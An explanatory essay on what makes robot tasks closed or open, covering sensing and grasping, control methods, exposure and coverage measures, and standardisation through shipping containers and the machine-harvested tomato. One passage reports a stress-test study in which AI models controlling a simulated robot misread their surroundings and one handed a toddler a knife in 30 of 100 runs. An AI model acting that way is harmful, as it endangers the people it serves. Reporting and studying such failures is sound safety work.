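# Closed and open tasks: how robots move from structured to unstructured work

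## Robots, tasks and exposure: the basic terms

A task is closed if it varies so little that a robot can do it reliably, and open if it varies more than robots can handle. Welding frames in a car plant is a closed task, because each frame stops in the same place and the robot arm welds the same joint every time. Robots took over this work decades ago. Clearing a collapsed house is an open task, and people still do nearly all of it. They rarely lift the same shape twice, some of the rubble is holding up the rest, and every piece they remove changes what is safe to do next. Most physical work falls somewhere between these two examples, and describing where it falls takes a few terms from robotics and labour economics.

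### What a robot is

A robot is a machine that senses and acts. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), an AI company's study of US jobs, uses nearly the same definition but requires the machine to be autonomous. The international standard, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), defines a robot more carefully as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy". "Actuated" means driven by motors, hydraulics or something similar. Autonomy is the ability to do the intended task based on the machine's current state and sensor readings, without a person stepping in.

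The boundary of the term "robot" is blurry. Anthropic's definition includes an automatic car wash but excludes a surgical system that a doctor steers throughout, according to InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study. ISO draws a similar line and classifies a remote-controlled arm as a "robotic device". But in Robohub's *Robotics and automation?* (2026), a conversation among members of an engineering society, Claudio Pacchierotti counts fully remote-controlled machines as robots. He also describes asking schoolchildren whether a washing machine is a robot. Most people would say no, although it does physical work and is highly automated. Ellen Rumley adds that countries count robot vacuum cleaners differently, which is part of the reason China can appear to produce millions more service robots than other countries.

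Industrial robots are easier to define. ISO defines one as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator, usually a jointed arm, programmable in three or more axes. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, uses this definition for its statistics, and reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that the world's stock reached 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year.

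Most of these machines do little more than repeat programmed motions. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) leave out the large majority of deployed industrial robots because these robots follow scripts or are controlled by a person. A welding arm still meets a definition that requires sensing, because it senses the position and speed of its own joints, but it may have almost no information about the world beyond them.

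The reasons are partly technical and partly financial. *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) described the robots of its day as arms that move parts or tools through a prespecified sequence, useful where engineers had already removed nearly all the variability from the workplace. For *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), Sanneman, Fourie and Shah interviewed European robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes, who said that the arm had become cheap but integration was still expensive. Integration means designing the work cell, programming the arm and connecting it to the rest of the line. An outside firm often does this work, and even a small change to the product can bring it back. So robots have mostly paid off in large plants that make the same thing for years, and much less in small firms with short, varied runs. An arm that repeats one motion all day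 may well be capable of others that nobody has found worth the cost of programming.

### Sensing, deciding, moving, gripping

A robot that has to do more than replay a recording needs to carry out four steps in sequence, and variation can cause any of them to fail.

A robot must first sense its surroundings. Cameras, laser rangefinders and touch or force sensors produce raw readings, which software uses to estimate what is there and where. One old method, structured light, projects a known pattern onto an object and works out the object's shape from how the pattern falls across it. Sensing is harder when one part hides another, the lighting shifts, a surface is shiny or the software cannot recognise an object. Sanneman and colleagues found that sensing systems were still not very robust on factory floors.

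The controller then has to choose which object to take, where to hold it and which path avoids a collision. Ayres and Miller give the example of an instruction to put a nut on a screw. A child can follow it without further detail, but a robot of 1981 needed someone to specify everything, including how to hold both pieces. A robot must also detect when a part is damaged and should leave the line, and when the job is finished. Variation causes failure at this stage when it creates a situation that neither the program nor the training covered.

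Moving is what robots do best. An arm needs three degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) to reach any point within its range, and three more to hold a tool there at any angle. By 1980, commercial arms could return to a position to within 0.3 millimetres, according to Ayres and Miller. But an arm that always returns to the same point will miss a part that has shifted by two centimetres. Clutter also makes movement harder, and uneven ground does so mainly for robots that travel.

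The grip comes last, or more generally the contact between the work and the end-effector, the device at the end of the arm, such as a gripper or a welding gun. Weight, friction, stiffness and fragility all matter here, and a camera may not detect any of them. Handling that leaves a cardboard box intact would crush a bag of crisps, and a cable sags or twists as the gripper moves it. Ayres and Miller noted that a tiny error in position, which is hard to measure directly, can produce a very large force at the point of contact. Force sensors help because that force is easy to measure. Even so, Sanneman and colleagues judged robots far less capable than people at gripping tasks such as picking parts from a bin.

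Errors also accumulate across the steps. If each of the four steps succeeded 99% of the time and failures were independent, the whole sequence would succeed about 96% of the time (0.99⁴), and a robot attempting 600 picks an hour would fail about 24 times. Good systems do better by checking the result and trying again, but this takes time and works only if the sensors detect the failure.

For a robot in the collapsed house, every step is difficult at once, but the welding arm avoids nearly all of these difficulties. A fixture holds the frame where the program requires it, an engineer made the decisions months ago, and the welding gun doesn't need to grip anything.

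### Programmed, learned and teleoperated control

In programmed control, a person specifies the motions in advance. The classic method is teach-and-repeat, which OSHA (1987), the US workplace safety agency, described. A trained operator uses a portable control box, called a teach pendant, to move the arm through the job in small steps. The arm moves slowly during teaching, at no more than 250 millimetres a second under the standard then in force, and afterwards replays the sequence. Most robots get their instructions this way, according to OSHA's technical manual. Programs can include some branching, such as waiting until a sensor detects a part, but a programmer has to foresee each branch. The method is therefore predictable, but it fails in situations the programmer did not foresee.

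In learned control, engineers train a model on examples, and the model produces the motions. Some of these models take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements directly; the broadly trained ones are called robot foundation models. General-purpose language models are starting to control robots too. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) likens such a model to the puppeteer of a robot body and reports that the old objections (too slow, poor at spatial reasoning, weak on cause and effect) are starting to lose force. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when the scenarios were presented in writing. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, however, they often misread their surroundings, and one of them brought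 a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. These results illustrate a gap between reasoning about a scene in words and perceiving it well enough to act, but the failure rates do not apply to real homes because the scenarios were designed to provoke failures. Learned control can cope with situations that no programmer wrote down, but it is hard to say beforehand which ones.

In teleoperated control, a person at a distance watches through cameras and steers the machine. Because that person does the sensing and deciding, a teleoperated machine can deal with a great deal of variety. It can also keep the person out of danger. But teleoperation alone does not free anyone from the work, which is a good reason to leave fully teleoperated machines out of a count of what robots can do. In practice the categories mix, since a mobile robot may travel on its own most of the time and still have a remote control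 for when it gets stuck. A video of a robot doing something impressive is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what was controlling it.

### Tasks, jobs and exposure

Machines rarely take over a whole job. A warehouse worker might unload trucks, pick orders, tape boxes, set aside damaged goods and show a new colleague around. A robot might manage two of those tasks. Economists therefore split jobs into tasks and study each one separately.

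The usual source for the split is O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. According to an Anthropic study of language models and the labour market, it lists the tasks of around 800 occupations. It contains some 19,000 task descriptions and includes ratings of the skills, physical abilities and working conditions each occupation involves. The descriptions are short and general. For example, a description of loading goods onto a truck does not specify whether the goods are identical cartons or a household's furniture, which may largely determine how hard the task is for a robot.

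Exposure measures how far a technology could perform the tasks in a job. Anthropic's example from the language-model study is teaching. AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so teachers count as less exposed than people whose entire job can be done remotely. Researchers calculate an occupation's exposure by scoring each task and averaging the scores, giving more weight to tasks that take more of the working day. Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* describes this procedure, including a second round of averaging that gives more weight to occupations with more workers. An occupation's exposure is E = Σ wₜsₜ, where wₜ is the share of working time that task t takes and sₜ is its score. For example, if a robot could fully do a task that fills half the day (score 1), partly do one that fills 30% (score 0.5), and do none of the rest (score 0), the job's exposure would be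 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65.

The 0.65 score does not mean that 65% of the people in the job will lose it. The score also leaves out price, regulation and customer preferences, so it doesn't show whether any employer would want the robot. An employer who buys the robot might give workers more of the remaining tasks, or hire more workers because the product has become cheaper to make.

Cohere (2026), another AI company, objects to how governments use one well-known set of exposure scores for language models, because the researchers who calculated them used a 2023 model and an American list of occupations, and treated work as a bundle of separate tasks. The last point is a deeper objection to adding up tasks at all, and it matters at least as much for robots. If a machine can do two tasks but can't carry the work from one to the other, a person still has to do that, and an average over listed tasks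 can easily miss it.

### Routine work and Moravec's observation

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave an influential account of which tasks should score high on exposure. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, and non-routine if people can do it but can't explain how. They classed repetitive assembly as routine manual work, and cleaning a building or driving a truck as non-routine manual work. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and have much less effect on non-routine manual ones.

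This fits the welding arm well. A monotonous task can still be non-routine in this sense. Picking parts out of a bin is monotonous, but the picker could not write down the rules for finding and grasping the next part. The weakness of the distinction is that it depends on somebody being able to state the rules, and learned control removes that requirement. Autor, Levy and Murnane classed driving through city traffic as non-routine. Robots now carry passengers, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention in passing, so machines can do some tasks that are non-routine in the 2003 sense.

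The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move about. Ayres and Miller had made a similar point about specific tasks seven years earlier. They called bin picking, cutting logs and fitting pieces of cloth together trivially easy for people and exceedingly difficult for a robot.

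Moravec argued that perception and movement feel effortless because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and less developed. Another explanation is a lack of data. Language models benefit from internet-scale text, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues note, but nobody has a comparable store of recorded physical skill. Both explanations could be true. If data is the main obstacle, robots could improve quickly once companies collect enough of it, but more recordings will help less if the skills are intrinsically hard to reproduce. Moravec's observation is a poor tool for ranking particular tasks. It is mainly a reason not to judge how hard a task will be for a robot by how much effort it takes a person.

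So we can't tell whether a machine can do a task from how monotonous it is or how easy people find it, and a model may be able to learn a rule even if nobody can state it. Which physical tasks can robots take over, and what changes whether they can take over a given task?

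## What makes a task closed or open

Psychologists have sorted human movements into closed and open skills since 1950. Roboticists describe the places where robots work as "structured" or "unstructured". Calling a robot's task closed or open draws on both traditions. This usage has no single known origin, and no economist seems to have made it a standard way to classify robot work.

### Where the words come from

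A closed skill, like shooting a basketball foul shot or tying a shoelace, takes place in surroundings that stay fixed. An open skill, like returning a lob in tennis, takes place in surroundings that keep changing, so the person has to keep adjusting. The psychologist Christopher Poulton introduced the distinction in a 1950 monograph, according to Lancaster University's *Motor skill*. Hay and Côté's *An Interactive Model to Teach Motor Skills* instead credits a paper he published in 1957.

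Most skills fall between closed and open. A baseball batter stands in nearly the same place every time, but the speed and location of the ball differ with each pitch. Hay and Côté, who wrote for teachers, coaches and therapists, advised that a teacher can make almost any task more closed. A small child can start learning to catch by sitting with legs apart while the teacher slowly rolls a large ball along the ground. The ball can't bounce, and the child's legs guide it into the hands. Later the teacher rolls it faster, uses a smaller ball, and eventually lets it bounce. An engineer does much the same thing by adding a guide rail so that parts reach a robot in the same position.

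In 1972 Antoinette Gentile split the single scale into several questions. *Why few older adults participate in complex motor skills* summarizes her scheme as four yes-or-no questions: whether the relevant surroundings move during the action, whether they change from one attempt to the next, whether the person has to travel, and whether the person has to handle an object. Together, the answers give 16 types of skill. In robot work, the answers to the first two questions can differ. Bottles on a steady conveyor move but each arrives the same way as the last, while groceries on a shelf stay still but the next shelf looks different.

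*Motor skill learning induces brain network plasticity* includes an objection to this distinction from the movement scientist Richard Schmidt, who argued that even a very repetitive skill stays closed only for a while, because muscles warm up and tire. Robots have a similar problem. Their gripper pads wear smooth and their cameras drift out of alignment, so a closed task may need maintenance to stay closed over several months.

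In robotics, a structured workplace has a stable, known layout. Ayres and Miller used the word "structured" for factories in 1981. *How Can Robots Succeed in Unstructured Environments?* describes the opposite case, in which the robot has only partial knowledge of its surroundings and objects can change without the robot detecting it. The robot also can't assume that its own actions worked, so it has to keep checking. In a kitchen, a cupboard door may hide a cup, and a lemon can look like a tennis ball from some angles.

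Economists have mostly borrowed the robotics terms. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) grades the physical difficulty of US job tasks on five levels, from purely digital work to tasks that require perceiving, moving and handling things all at once under time pressure. Two of the middle levels are "structured manipulation" and "unstructured manipulation", which differ in whether someone could fully engineer the workspace.

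In writing about automation, "closed" and "open" can also describe demand for work. In *More than programming?* (2023), a closed job is one with a fixed amount of work. Window cleaning is closed because there is no point in cleaning a window that is still clean, while chemistry is open because cheaper chemistry leads to more of it. Window cleaning could be closed in this sense and still be an open task for a robot that has to deal with balconies, shutters and old frames.

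### Feedback, routine work and open-ended goals

Closed and open tasks are easily confused with closed-loop and open-loop control. A closed-loop controller measures the result of its action and corrects it, as a thermostat does, while an open-loop controller carries out its instructions without checking the result. A robot can sometimes do a closed task with open-loop control because nothing has changed since the last time, though even the welding arm uses feedback to control its joints. An open task nearly always needs closed-loop control, because the robot has to respond to things that nobody could specify beforehand.

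A task can also be closed without being routine, in the economists' sense of following rules that somebody can state. Bin picking is closed for a robot whose learned model does it reliably, even if nobody can state the rules for it.

An open task also needn't have an open-ended goal, such as "make this room nicer". *Humanoid Robots and Humanoid AI* (2024) uses "open" very broadly, to cover tasks without firm goals, data of an unknown kind and actions beyond what the designers planned. But "get the man out from under the slab" has a definite goal, and it is still an open task because so many different things might be lying on the slab.

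### The dimensions of openness

Tasks can be open in several ways, and a task that is very open in one way may be entirely closed in another.

The most obvious factor is how much the objects vary. They can differ in shape, size, weight, stiffness and the position in which they arrive, but only differences that affect the robot's action count. A thousand cartons with different pictures on the side may be a single kind of object for a gripper if they all have the same dimensions. Two identical shirts can be quite different objects if one is lying flat and the other is in a heap.

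Layout can vary separately from the objects. PickNik, a robotics software company, describes a strawberry farm where the robot follows fixed rows but the berries hang in different places on each plant. It compares this with a factory arm bolted to one spot that picks randomly oriented parts out of boxes. PickNik calls both cases semi-structured. The label is reasonable, but it doesn't specify whether the unsolved part is the layout or the objects.

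The goal can change too. Lewis, Fitzgerald and Liu (1996), in *Robotics*, wrote that the use of robots had lagged behind expectations where goals or performance requirements change, such as in factories that make many products in small numbers. A shop may want a shirt folded around a card for display, while the shirt's owner may want it folded to fit a drawer. Both goals are clear, but the robot must determine which one applies and be able to fold the shirt either way.

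A task with many steps can still be closed, since it can be the same every time. Hay and Côté cite the twisting somersault vault, a closed skill that still demands a lot of attention because it involves so many movements. Length still matters for a robot because errors accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of success, failures are independent and the robot can't recover from them, a 20-step job succeeds only about 82% of the time. A mistake at one step can also leave the robot in a situation that never arises when everything goes well.

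People add variation by walking through the robot's path and leaving things in unexpected places, and they sometimes get hurt. Factories used to deal with this by keeping workers and robots strictly apart, as the BBC's *Rise of the robots* describes. But people can also make a task less open. *How Can Robots Succeed in Unstructured Environments?* lists human help as a resource, since a person can point at the right object, explain something or demonstrate a new skill. A robot may find it easier to work with a colleague who knows how it works than alone among unfamiliar objects.

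The last dimension is whether errors can be undone. A robot can shake out a badly folded towel and start again, but it can't reassemble a glass it has dropped. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga use a related test to identify their hardest level of physical work, which is whether a five-second pause would cause failure. A robot that can safely stop has time to take another look or call a person. Irreversible errors raise the success rate that an employer should demand before calling the robot reliable, though they don't add variation to the world.

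The right weights for adding these dimensions into one score would depend on the robot. A robot with excellent cameras and a clumsy hand might cope well with a changing layout but badly with soft objects, while another might have the reverse problem.

### Variation in the world, or variation the robot can't handle

In an article from the World Economic Forum (2019), the economist David Autor observes that car manufacturers use robots to install windscreens, but the firms that replace broken ones send technicians. The technician has to remove the broken glass, prepare the frame and fit a new pane, and the car may be of any age and in any condition. Autor judged that no robot of the time could adapt well enough to do this at a sensible cost.

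We could explain this by saying that the repair shop has more variation than the factory, or that it has more variation than the robot can handle. Both explanations are true of windscreens, but they lead to different definitions of openness.

Openness can be read as the amount of variation in the world. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's scale works roughly this way, because they grade what a task inherently requires. They place recent progress in strawberry harvesting at the unstructured level, and mention that the company Harvest CROO announced in April 2025 that its robots had reached commercial parity. Strawberry picking stays at that level as the harvesters improve, because the plants are as irregular as before.

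On the other reading, a task is open when its variation goes beyond what a given robot handles reliably. How open it is depends on how many of the situations that arise in the workplace the robot can't handle reliably, whereas on the first reading it depends on how numerous and varied those situations are. Tidying up the workplace reduces the range of situations, which makes the task less open on both readings. Improving the robot without changing the workplace makes the task less open only on the second reading, and the task becomes closed once the robot reliably handles every situation that arises there.

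This is a good reason to prefer the second reading if the aim is to understand what robots can take over. Another is that low variation doesn't guarantee that a robot can do the work, because the robot may lack the necessary dexterity. Anthropic found that current robots can do little of the work in nursing or general repair, even in highly controlled environments.

How much variation a robot faces also depends on what it can recognise, so the same kitchen may be more orderly for one robot than for another. Cups, coffee mugs and teapots look very different, but most have handles. *How Can Robots Succeed in Unstructured Environments?* describes how a robot that can find the handle no longer needs a complete model of each object. The paper's main hypothesis is that robots succeed in messy places by exploiting structure such as handles, doors and corridors.

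The second reading has drawbacks. Calling a task closed requires saying which robot, which workplace and roughly when. It also stretches the ordinary meaning of "open", because a task with no variation counts as open if the robot can't do it. Hay and Côté avoided this by keeping the task and the learner on separate scales. In their example of basketball dribbling, a skilled pupil starts with a fairly open exercise, and a beginner practises standing still. Each exercise is equally open for both pupils, and only its difficulty differs. Separate scales are tidier, but an employer deciding whether to buy a robot needs to know about the combination of task and robot.

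Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Can machines replace human workers?*, would object to both readings. He argues that whether work can be automated depends on how people have organised it rather than on the content of the task. In his view, machines can take over work only after people have removed the need for judgement and reduced it to predefined operations. His historical example is Taylorism, the management system that broke jobs into prescribed motions, which he says were typically introduced before the machines.

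This describes the welding line well, and closing a task does often begin with changes to the work that have nothing to do with robots. It is less convincing as a general rule, because a harvesting robot has to choose which berries are ripe, and the berries have not become any more standardised. Fernandez Macias replies to cases like this that AI's apparent agency is only simulated, since a real agent could refuse to do the work. That distinction may matter a great deal for other questions, but a robot doesn't need to be able to refuse work in order to pick berries.

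### Coverage

The second reading suggests a way to measure how close a task is to being closed. Coverage is the share of situations arising in a workplace in which the robot meets the required success rate. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of the situations, the robot succeeds at it with probability sᵢ, and the required rate is r, then

coverage = Σ pᵢ, adding up only the types for which sᵢ ≥ r.

Take an invented laundry that folds 100 items an hour and requires a 95% success rate.

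| Item | Number per hour | Success rate | Meets 95%? | Expected failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | 60 | 99% | Yes | 0.6 |
| T-shirts | 30 | 95% | Yes | 1.5 |
| Other garments | 10 | 75% | No | 2.5 |

The robot meets the requirement for towels and T-shirts, so coverage is 90%. Folding is still an open task in this laundry because one item in ten is of a kind the robot can't handle reliably.

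The robot fails on a quarter of the other garments, and these ten items cause more than half of all the failures. The average success rate is still 95.4%, which is above the requirement, so a manager who looked only at the average might conclude that the robot was good enough for everything.

The laundry can get to 100% coverage in two ways. It can refuse the ten other garments, which leaves 90 items that all meet the requirement. Or engineers can improve the robot until it folds the other garments 95% of the time, so that all 100 items meet it. Coverage is the same either way, but the robot does less work if the laundry refuses the ten garments. A person or machine then has to pick them out of the pile, and somebody still has to fold them or turn the customers away. A coverage figure should therefore come with the number of items refused.

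The result also depends heavily on the required rate. If the laundry asked for 96%, the T-shirts would fail and coverage would drop from 90% to 60%, even though the robot folds as well as before. At 99.5%, coverage would be zero. This is awkward, but the same machine really can be ready for a customer who tolerates some creased shirts and useless to one who doesn't.

### Narrow descriptions and rare disasters

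Almost any task looks closed if it is described narrowly enough. A robot might succeed 999 times out of 1,000 at folding a particular towel that lies flat with one corner towards the gripper, but it doesn't follow that the robot can do laundry. Videos of robots often invite that conclusion, because the viewer sees one towel being folded and imagines the robot doing the rest of the laundry.

The definition of coverage avoids this by counting situations in the proportions in which they arise in a workplace. "Fold this towel" is a fair description only if the towels arrive that way, as they might in a plant that washes one type of towel and has a machine to spread it out. In most homes they don't. Similarly, we can't classify "fit a windscreen" as closed or open until we know whether the car is on a production line or in somebody's driveway.

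Descriptions can also be too broad. O*NET, the US database of job tasks, has a single entry for diagnosing and repairing heating systems. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga split it in two, because diagnosis takes judgement but no physical contact, while repair takes less thought but requires handling things in unpredictable places. Splitting every such entry turned about 18,800 tasks into 23,850 units. Without the split, a machine that did half the job perfectly might get no credit, or one that did only the easy half might get credit for both.

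The coverage formula has the same problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as one type of situation. If the laundry treats all 100 items as a single type, the success rate is 95.4% and coverage rises to 100%. If it groups the T-shirts with the other garments as "clothing", the success rate for clothing is 90% and coverage drops to 60%. A sensible rule is to separate situations when the robot's success rate clearly differs between them, and to choose the categories before seeing which ones give the best result. That still leaves some room for judgement, so two honest people could report different coverage for the same robot.

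Rare failures that do great harm are a more serious problem. A robot that pulls linen carts through a hospital might complete 9,999 of 10,000 trips without trouble and knock over a patient on the other. With a 95% requirement, its coverage would be 100%, the same as if it had only arrived late on that trip.

Using a single required success rate for everything would be wrong here. The hospital could demand 95% for arriving on time and a far higher rate for not hitting anyone, because hitting someone does more harm. People tolerate so little error in driving for the same reason. Or the hospital could estimate expected harm separately, as Σ pᵢ(1 − sᵢ)hᵢ, where hᵢ is the harm from a failure in situation i, but it would then have to put a creased sheet and a broken hip on the same scale, which is difficult. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga plan to treat the consequences of failure as a separate dimension,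 which seems better than combining them into a general difficulty score.

Even when the requirement is right, it is hard to tell whether a robot meets it. If a robot makes n attempts without failing, and the attempts are independent and typical of the work, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. So 60 good folds in a row show, with that confidence, that a robot fails on fewer than 5% of towels. Showing that a robot hits someone on fewer than one trip in a million would take about three million trips without a collision, and testers would have to start the count again after any software change that affected how the robot moved.

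## Why standardised inputs make automation easier

An employer can automate an open task by getting a better robot or by making the work easier for the robot. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and helped found AI research, summarised this choice in 1960: "We can adapt organism to environment or environment to organism" (quoted in Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*).

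Langlois illustrates this with the crossing of North America. The first explorers from the east walked and climbed, because human legs can cross almost any ground. Railway companies later changed the ground to suit the locomotive, which is fast and carries a great deal but needs tracks. Laying them was only worthwhile once enough people were heading west.

Simon was far too optimistic about adaptable machines, predicting that in much less than 25 years they would be technically able to do every job in an organisation. But even he thought that eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than the problem-solving brain. If he was right about that, changing the surroundings was more practical for most physical work than building machines that could adapt to them.

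David Autor drew the same distinction in 2014 and 2015, and called the two options environmental control and machine learning. Both are ways to automate skills whose rules nobody can state, a problem that the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up as "we know more than we can tell". Machine learning infers the rules from examples, while environmental control changes the workplace so that the machine doesn't need them.

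Autor's examples include warehouse robots that carry uniform shelves and self-driving cars that rely on detailed maps, but his best one is the ordinary road. A car needs smooth, hard ground, and it seems versatile because people have laid so much of it. He cites an estimate that paved and other hard surfaces, mostly roads and car parks, cover about 43,000 square miles of the 48 adjoining US states, roughly the land area of Ohio.

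### What uniformity does for a machine

If every object has the same shape, the robot doesn't have to identify each one. An engineer can work out once where the robot should hold the object and how hard it should squeeze. A sensor may still check that an object is there, but that is much easier than identifying it.

A robot does not need to search for a part that is always in the same position. A robot taking parts from a tray with one slot per part can go straight to the right coordinates, and no part hides another. A person or another machine has to load the tray, though, so the searching may only have moved to an earlier step.

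Fixtures and guides let a robot tolerate small positioning errors. Suppose a robot has to put a 10 mm peg into a 10.2 mm hole. The clearance is 0.1 mm on each side, so an arm that can be off by 0.3 mm will often miss. If an engineer cuts a slope 1 mm wide around the mouth of the hole, the same arm can be off by about 1.1 mm and the slope will still guide the peg in, provided that the peg or the part can shift a little.

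Markings make automation easier by supplying information that a machine would otherwise have to work out. A sorting machine that reads barcodes doesn't need to work out what is in a parcel or where it should go. *Infrastructure to support robots*, by McFassel and Shell, gives the example of a warehouse where robots take a long way round because they can't reliably detect obstacles between parked trucks. High-visibility tape lets them take the short route safely. Machines that rely on markings need those markings to be correct, though, and if a person or another machine puts the wrong barcode on a parcel, it will go to the wrong city.

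Uniformity also lets an engineer write a program once and copy it to every factory that has the same parts, trays and machines. This matters because integration costs much more than the robot arm. Sanneman and colleagues found that programming interfaces and communication protocols were not standardised across robot makers, so expertise with one company's robots didn't fully carry over to another's.

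Machines designed for standardised inputs handle any remaining variation badly. Langlois points out that the danger grows with speed, and that a single round peg can stop a fast line built for square ones. To protect such lines, factories use inspectors to remove bad parts, maintenance workers to fix what has worn out, and schedulers to make sure the right material arrives on time. Standardising therefore often shifts variation to people who can deal with it instead of removing it.

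### The shipping container

Loading a ship used to be a very open task. Levinson, in *The Box That Shrank the World*, reports that the *Warrior*, which sailed from Brooklyn to Germany in 1954, carried 194,582 bags, barrels, crates and cartons. Dockworkers moved each one into a warehouse, out again and down into the hold, where they wedged it in so it wouldn't shift in heavy seas. Loading and unloading made up more than a third of the cost of the voyage.

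Railways and ship lines had used steel containers for cargo since the 1920s, but at first these saved little. A docker had to climb on top of each one to attach hooks to its corners, and other dockers then shoved it into place among the barrels and bales.

Malcom McLean, who owned a trucking company, changed both the ship and the box. On 26 April 1956, a crane in Newark lifted 58 truck bodies into steel frames on the deck of his converted tanker, the *Ideal X*. McLean's accountants put the cost of loading at 15.8 cents a ton, about 97% less than the $5.83 for an average ship. The lower figure comes from the company's own books, covers one voyage and excludes the cost of filling the boxes.

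McLean achieved this before any common standard existed, because his boxes only had to match his own ships and cranes. Other companies then introduced containers of different sizes. Some were 17 feet long and others 28 or 35, and most of the 58,000 privately owned containers in the United States in 1959 were under 8 feet. The Australian National Maritime Museum's *Setting the standard* (2018) describes different lifting points too, with slots for forklifts on some containers, eyes on top for hooks on others, and special corner fittings on others. Because of these differences, each ship line would have needed its own cranes in every port it visited.

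American transport companies began talks on standardising containers in 1958 at the urging of the US Navy, which feared having to supply troops with incompatible ships and containers (Levinson, 2017, *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time*). Engineers argued for years about the thickness of end walls and the placement of holes in corner fittings. McLean eventually let everyone use his company's patented fittings for free. By 1966 ISO, the international standards body, had agreed that containers moving between countries should be 20 or 40 feet long and 8 feet wide.

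Invention & Technology's *Evolution of a Box* notes that the standard lengths left out the 35-foot containers McLean's own company used, so it had to convert several ships. Other shipping lines had to buy new ships and equipment. Ports with old piers and narrow streets, such as London and San Francisco, were badly suited to containers and tried to keep their old way of working. Many dockworkers lost their jobs, and after repeated strikes American port employers agreed in the early 1960s to pay displaced workers.

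Standardisation mostly removed variety from the outsides of shipping containers, so shippers kept nearly all the variety they cared about. USC Dornsife's *The Box* (2020) lists refrigerated containers, tanks, open-topped containers and "garmentainers", which have racks for hanging clothes. A crane can lift all of these in the same way. Somebody still has to pack crates and cartons into them, so much of the irregular handling moved from the docks to factories and warehouses.

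Standard boxes also made it possible to automate the terminals. In the most modern ones, Levinson writes, computer-controlled cranes lift containers off the trucks and stack them, and driverless vehicles later carry them to the pier. But automation came decades after the standard, and many ports are still only partly automated. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found some automation at all ten of the largest American container ports. Only four used automated equipment to load, unload and move containers, while the other six used things like automated gates and tracking software. CBS News counts three fully automated terminals in the country, all in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

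The results of port automation are disputed. The Pacific Maritime Association (2022), which represents employers, commissioned a study that reported that automation at two terminals benefited both trade and dockworkers. According to SupplyChainBrain, a study for the dockworkers' union that year concluded that automation at two terminals had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs. Both sponsors had a stake in the findings. GAO, which had a smaller stake, heard that automation could make work safer and more efficient, but also that one port's automated equipment was slower than conventional machines. Standard containers are evidently not enough to make automation pay, and GAO lists labour agreements, costs and the port's priorities among the factors operators consider.

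Some of the work around the container has also been hard to automate. Lashing means fastening containers to a ship so that they don't move at sea, and workers often do it by hand with heavy steel rods. *Widespread container securing system innovation* (Bylett, 2026) reports that companies were still developing automated systems for it in November 2026.

### The machine-harvested tomato

Californian growers and researchers went further and changed the tomato plant to suit a machine. Tomatoes on one plant used to ripen at different times, so crews went through a field three or four times and picked only the ripe fruit. They had to judge each tomato and handle it gently.

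In the 1940s Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, began breeding a tomato that a machine could pick. He wanted fruit that ripened at nearly the same time, came off the vine easily and was firm enough to survive rough handling. Coby Lorenzen, an engineer at the university, led the development of the harvester, which cuts the whole plant off at the ground, lifts it and shakes the fruit loose. This destroys the plants, so the machine can pass through a field only once and would have been nearly useless with the old varieties.

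On early models of the new machine, a crew rode along and sorted the fruit by hand, removing green tomatoes and lumps of soil. Breeding had made picking a closed task, but sorting remained open until manufacturers added electronic sorters in the 1970s.

Mechanical harvesters picked less than 2% of California's processing tomatoes (for canning, sauce and ketchup) in 1963 and about 95% in 1968. The new varieties were necessary for this change, but they weren't the only cause. At the end of 1964 the US government ended the Bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican farm workers, and growers expected trouble finding enough pickers.

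In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner describes who gained and lost from the mechanical tomato harvester in California. The machine saved roughly five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could justify, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner also cites an estimate that mechanisation had eliminated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s, and calls the tomatoes bred for the machine less tasty than the old ones.

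The public paid for much of the research through the university. Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler, in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* (1970), estimated a gross return of around 1,000% on research and development spending. They also found that the benefits would have remained large even after compensating the workers for their lost wages. The workers received no compensation, whereas the dockworkers had a union strong enough to win some.

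### Part feeders and simpler products

Factories could not standardise much until they could make parts accurately. Langlois dates this accuracy to the early twentieth century, when machine tools became precise enough to make genuinely interchangeable parts. Ford began to introduce its moving assembly line in 1913. A worker who has to file each part until it fits is doing a fairly open task, which is unnecessary when the parts always fit.

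Identical parts can still arrive in a jumble. Ayres and Miller wrote that a robot would need both sensing and the ability to learn and plan to cope with parts in non-standard positions. A factory can avoid needing either by using a part feeder, which delivers the parts in a standard position.

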